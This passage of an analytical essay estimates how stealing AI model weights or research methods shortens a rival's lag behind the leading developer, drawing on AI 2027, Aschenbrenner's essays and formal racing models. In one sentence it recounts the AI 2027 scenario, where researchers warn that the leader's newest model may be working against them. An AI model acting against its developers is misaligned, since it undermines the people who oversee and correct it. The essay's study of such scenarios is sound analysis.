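| No progress of its own | Grows by 12 months a year | No limit | 1 to 13 months | 7 months |

Yearly theft cuts the distant follower's average lag by 17 months, but the closest follower's by less than half a month. A thief with no research of its own would trail the leader by seven months on average, about as far behind as the best open-weight models already are. To stay within four months by theft alone, it would have to steal a new model every three months.

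### If the stolen model can do research

This result changes if the stolen model speeds up the follower's own research, because work done with the model's help remains useful after the model is out of date. Suppose that the follower's own AI makes its research n times as fast as unaided humans would, and that the stolen one makes it m times as fast. As a rough extension of the same calculation,

lasting cut in the lag = (1 − n ÷ m) × (L − d)

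A follower that is four months behind (L = 4), with d = 1, permanently shortens its lag by one month if its own AI doubles its research speed and the stolen model triples it. A follower that is 24 months behind and has no useful AI of its own (n = 1) cuts its lag by almost 21 months if it steals a model that makes research ten times as fast. Both results assume that the follower has enough computing power to use the model as well as the leader does.

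How much AI will speed up AI research is uncertain. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI begins to speed up AI research.

AI 2027 describes what a theft might do if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. In its scenario, a Chinese project is about six months behind when it steals the leader's model in February 2027. The model can triple the speed of algorithmic research. By August the project is two months behind, whereas the L − d calculation would have put it six months behind again. It stays closer because it uses the stolen model for research and because a spy keeps supplying methods until the summer. It still works at only half the leader's pace. If the leader's pace were constant, the project would be three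 months behind after six months, and if that pace were rising, the gap would be somewhat smaller. The two-month figure is therefore at least consistent with the scenario's assumptions.

Although the theft cuts the lag from six months to two, the gap in methods grows. Before the theft, AI makes the leader's algorithmic research 1.5 to 3 times as fast, so a six-month lead equals 9 to 18 months of work at the human pace. Between June and August the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months. Military planners might care more about the gap in methods than about the dates.

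The scenario's authors chose these numbers for a story. They thought the progress they described for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, and they later moved some of their forecasts to later dates. The scenario is more useful for showing how its assumptions interact than as evidence that a theft would save four months.

### Computing power as the lasting advantage

AI 2027 attributes the Chinese project's slower pace mainly to compute. The project has about half as much as the leading American company, spread over poorer chips of different kinds that are hard to connect. Compute also limits the American company. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of its newest model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed, but its algorithmic research goes only four times as fast, partly because experiments also need chips. A thief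 that uses stolen weights to run thousands of AI researchers may therefore still be held back by a shortage of chips for experiments.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a more general argument for why large spenders stay ahead. They describe a model's performance p as depending on the money invested in compute, i:

p = f(i)

Developers get better AI performance for the same money over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Followers can therefore afford a level of performance that only the leaders could reach before (the access effect), while the leaders get more for what they spend (the performance effect). Abilities spread as a result, but the biggest investors still discover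 new ones first.

In these terms, stealing methods gives the follower the leader's f but leaves the follower's own i unchanged. The larger investor stays ahead, though by less than if it had kept its methods secret. Stealing weights goes further, because the thief gets the result of the leader's investment in one model without paying for the training.

The argument assumes that followers can't match the leaders' spending and that better performance remains worth having. Pilz and colleagues accept that a ceiling on performance would let followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since have hardly mattered. Their model is also conceptual, and they make no claim about how steep its curves are.

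The measured lags suggest that the advantage from compute can be small. If spending ten times as much on compute puts a developer only about half a year ahead, compute protects a lead less than the theory might suggest. It might protect a lead better once running many copies of a model becomes as important as training one.

### Stolen methods

Stolen methods can improve every model the follower trains afterwards. RAND, an American research organisation, says in a report on algorithmic insights that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. It warns that theft of such insights "could compress years of AI progress". At a threefold gain each year, methods that make compute ten times as effective represent about two years of progress (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1), and a hundredfold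 gain represents about four.

Stealing methods saves a follower those years only if it would otherwise have had to wait that long for them. The follower must also train a new model to benefit from the methods, and the final training run alone may take about three months. If adapting the methods takes another month, the delay d is four months, and a follower only four months behind gains nothing from a single theft. A follower that would otherwise have taken 24 months to find the same methods would benefit from them for 20 months.

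Ongoing theft seems more plausible for methods than for weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts important insights at about a kilobyte a month and a model's weights at two terabytes. He says the weights are about a million times larger, though his figures imply about two billion. He also estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading company have broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. But a thief needs a serious AI programme of its own to use stolen methods. In AI 2027, Russia regularly steals American methods but gains little because it has no notable AI project.

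### The case for much tighter security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that theft could destroy the American lead in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. He worried that China would steal a model that could automate AI research just before progress accelerated. China could then use the model to do its own research even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish."

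The lasting-cut formula gives a similar result for a distant follower with plenty of compute. For a follower short of compute, it is too strong to say the lead would "vanish", and even AI 2027, which raises the same concern as Aschenbrenner, keeps China behind. Aschenbrenner argues that China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States and may be less cautious, so equal models could be enough for it to win. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much compute China will have when the theft happens.

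He also expected unpublished methods to become worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, which would put American companies years ahead if they could keep their secrets. In 2024 he predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and China's lag is still measured in months. The short lag is consistent with his prediction, but also with Chinese researchers having found similar methods themselves or learned them lawfully. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute probably could not stay so close if it also lacked methods worth another factor of ten.

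Situational Awareness quotes an even stronger claim by the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If he was right, today's lags persist despite continuing theft, so this kind of theft does not close the gap. If he was wrong, followers have come within months of the leaders without such theft, and it could shorten their lag by only those few months. In both cases, stolen methods would help less than the figure of 10 to 100 suggests, at least while progress continues at roughly its present pace.

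*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that protection good enough to stop a determined state is a long way off and would greatly slow research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner replies that it is better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. That comparison assumes that theft takes the whole lead. A 10 per cent slowdown sets the leader back about 1.2 months a year. In the table, yearly theft of weights shortens a four-month lead by an average of only 0.4 months, so the protection would shorten it more than the thefts would. Yearly theft shortens a 24-month lead by 17 months, far more than the protection would. Protection is also more worthwhile if models speed up research, and it keeps dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, whatever the size of the lead.

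Most people who work on the problem seem to expect a theft eventually. Dean reports strong agreement, in an anonymous poll at AI security workshops, that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most people are.

### How much a lead is worth

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one to two years because it would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force both countries to rush. He also writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will have a decisive military advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this as a separate premise that needs its own defence. A country could have a long lead in AI without gaining that advantage.

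In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the lags in earlier races, including those for nuclear weapons and space flight, in which the closest rival was typically a few months to a few years behind. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, even a short lead could be decisive. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

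A long lead need not be decisive. The United States had the only atomic bombs for 49 months and did not use them to dominate the world. In a reading group that Katja Grace hosted (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant suggested that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses in 1941–42 and could have survived the loss of a few more cities. Espionage may have shortened the monopoly by a year or two, but it is far from clear that a longer one would have changed the outcome.

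Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed with a view he had heard several times, that trade and theft would spread AI progress among so many projects that none could get a decisive advantage. In AI 2027, a scenario he later co-wrote, theft brings the follower closer but doesn't stop the leader from pulling away again.

### Theft and the danger of a close race

A theft that brings rivals closer could also make them less careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined this danger with a formal model of two states. Technology does not leak in their model, which deals with what each state knows about the other's capability, but it still helps in thinking about theft. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state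 1 wins is

P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here m measures how strongly a small advantage in performance affects who wins the race. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

Suppose a theft halves the follower's performance disadvantage from 0.4 to 0.2, and neither state changes its safety. The follower's chance of winning rises from 40 to 45 per cent if m = 1, and from 12 to 27 per cent if m = 5. The theft matters more when m is higher because small leads then have more effect on who wins.

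In the full model, both states also adjust their level of safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Overall, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, unless the race is highly decisive. So spying that only reveals the size of the lead may reduce the danger, but stealing the technology may increase it by making the race close. AI 2027 describes similar pressure in a close race. When researchers warn that the leader's newest model may be working against them, executives point out that China is only two months behind.

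*Safety Not Guaranteed* also models states racing to use a risky technology. In its model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. A theft that let it catch up could therefore lead it to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) comes closer to modelling leaks. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, one firm's early success can help its rival by showing that the problem is solvable. But firms in this model choose whether to reveal a success, and news of it spreads only if a firm solves the first stage soon after the race begins.

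More recent models focus on AI. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms share the risk of a disaster and decide how far to push the technology before they stop. In an extension, neither firm can immediately see that the other has stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals see what a firm has developed only after it is deployed. Spies could shorten such delays without transferring any technology, which might make it easier for rivals to trust an agreement to slow down. These models clarify who would react to a theft and how, but they don't include estimates of how many months it would take off a lead.

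### Weights compared with blueprints

*Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* (Ord, 2022) suggests that the bomb projects can guide developers of technologies such as AI. The comparison works better for some kinds of stolen material than for others.

| Question | Stolen drawings and recipes | Stolen model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work without the makers? | Often not until the follower has learned the missing skills | Yes, on suitable computers |
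| What plant does it need? | Usually a new or adapted one | Chips and power, which the follower may already have |
| What does each extra copy take? | Materials and labour | Computing power to run it |
| How soon does it fall behind the leader? | Usually years | Months |
| Can it help make its successor? | Only by teaching engineers | Perhaps, by doing research itself |

The biggest difference between stolen weights and stolen drawings is that drawings leave out tacit knowledge, while weights contain the result of their makers' skill in a form that a computer can use directly. But the thief still needs methods and experienced people to train the next model, much as followers did in the earlier cases.

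Stolen weights would give a thief less than Aschenbrenner suggests when he compares them to an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. A duplicate bomb would include its plutonium, but a thief with stolen weights would still need chips to run the model. Chips and power are the closest equivalent to the uranium and industrial plant whose shortage delayed the Soviet bomb. They would limit a thief less at first, because running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it. But a follower could soon run short if it wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies for research or across a whole economy.

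The rapid pace of AI also makes one-off theft less valuable than it was for weapons. A 1945 atomic bomb was still devastating in 1949, but an AI model four years behind the leaders would have little commercial value today. Age matters less for dangerous uses, because a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems can still do so after a better one appears. However, defenders with the better model may find those weaknesses first.

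No earlier case is a good guide to the last row of the table. The closest is probably the Soviet Union's acquisition of Western chip-making machinery, because engineers could use it to make new things, not just to learn how someone else had made theirs. But those machines could not design better machines. If AI models become able to do most of the work of designing their successors, the slow recoveries and short-lived gains in the earlier cases will be a poor guide to how long a stolen advantage lasts. Until then, the earlier cases are quite a good guide to the effects of stolen methods, but only a partial guide to those of stolen weights.
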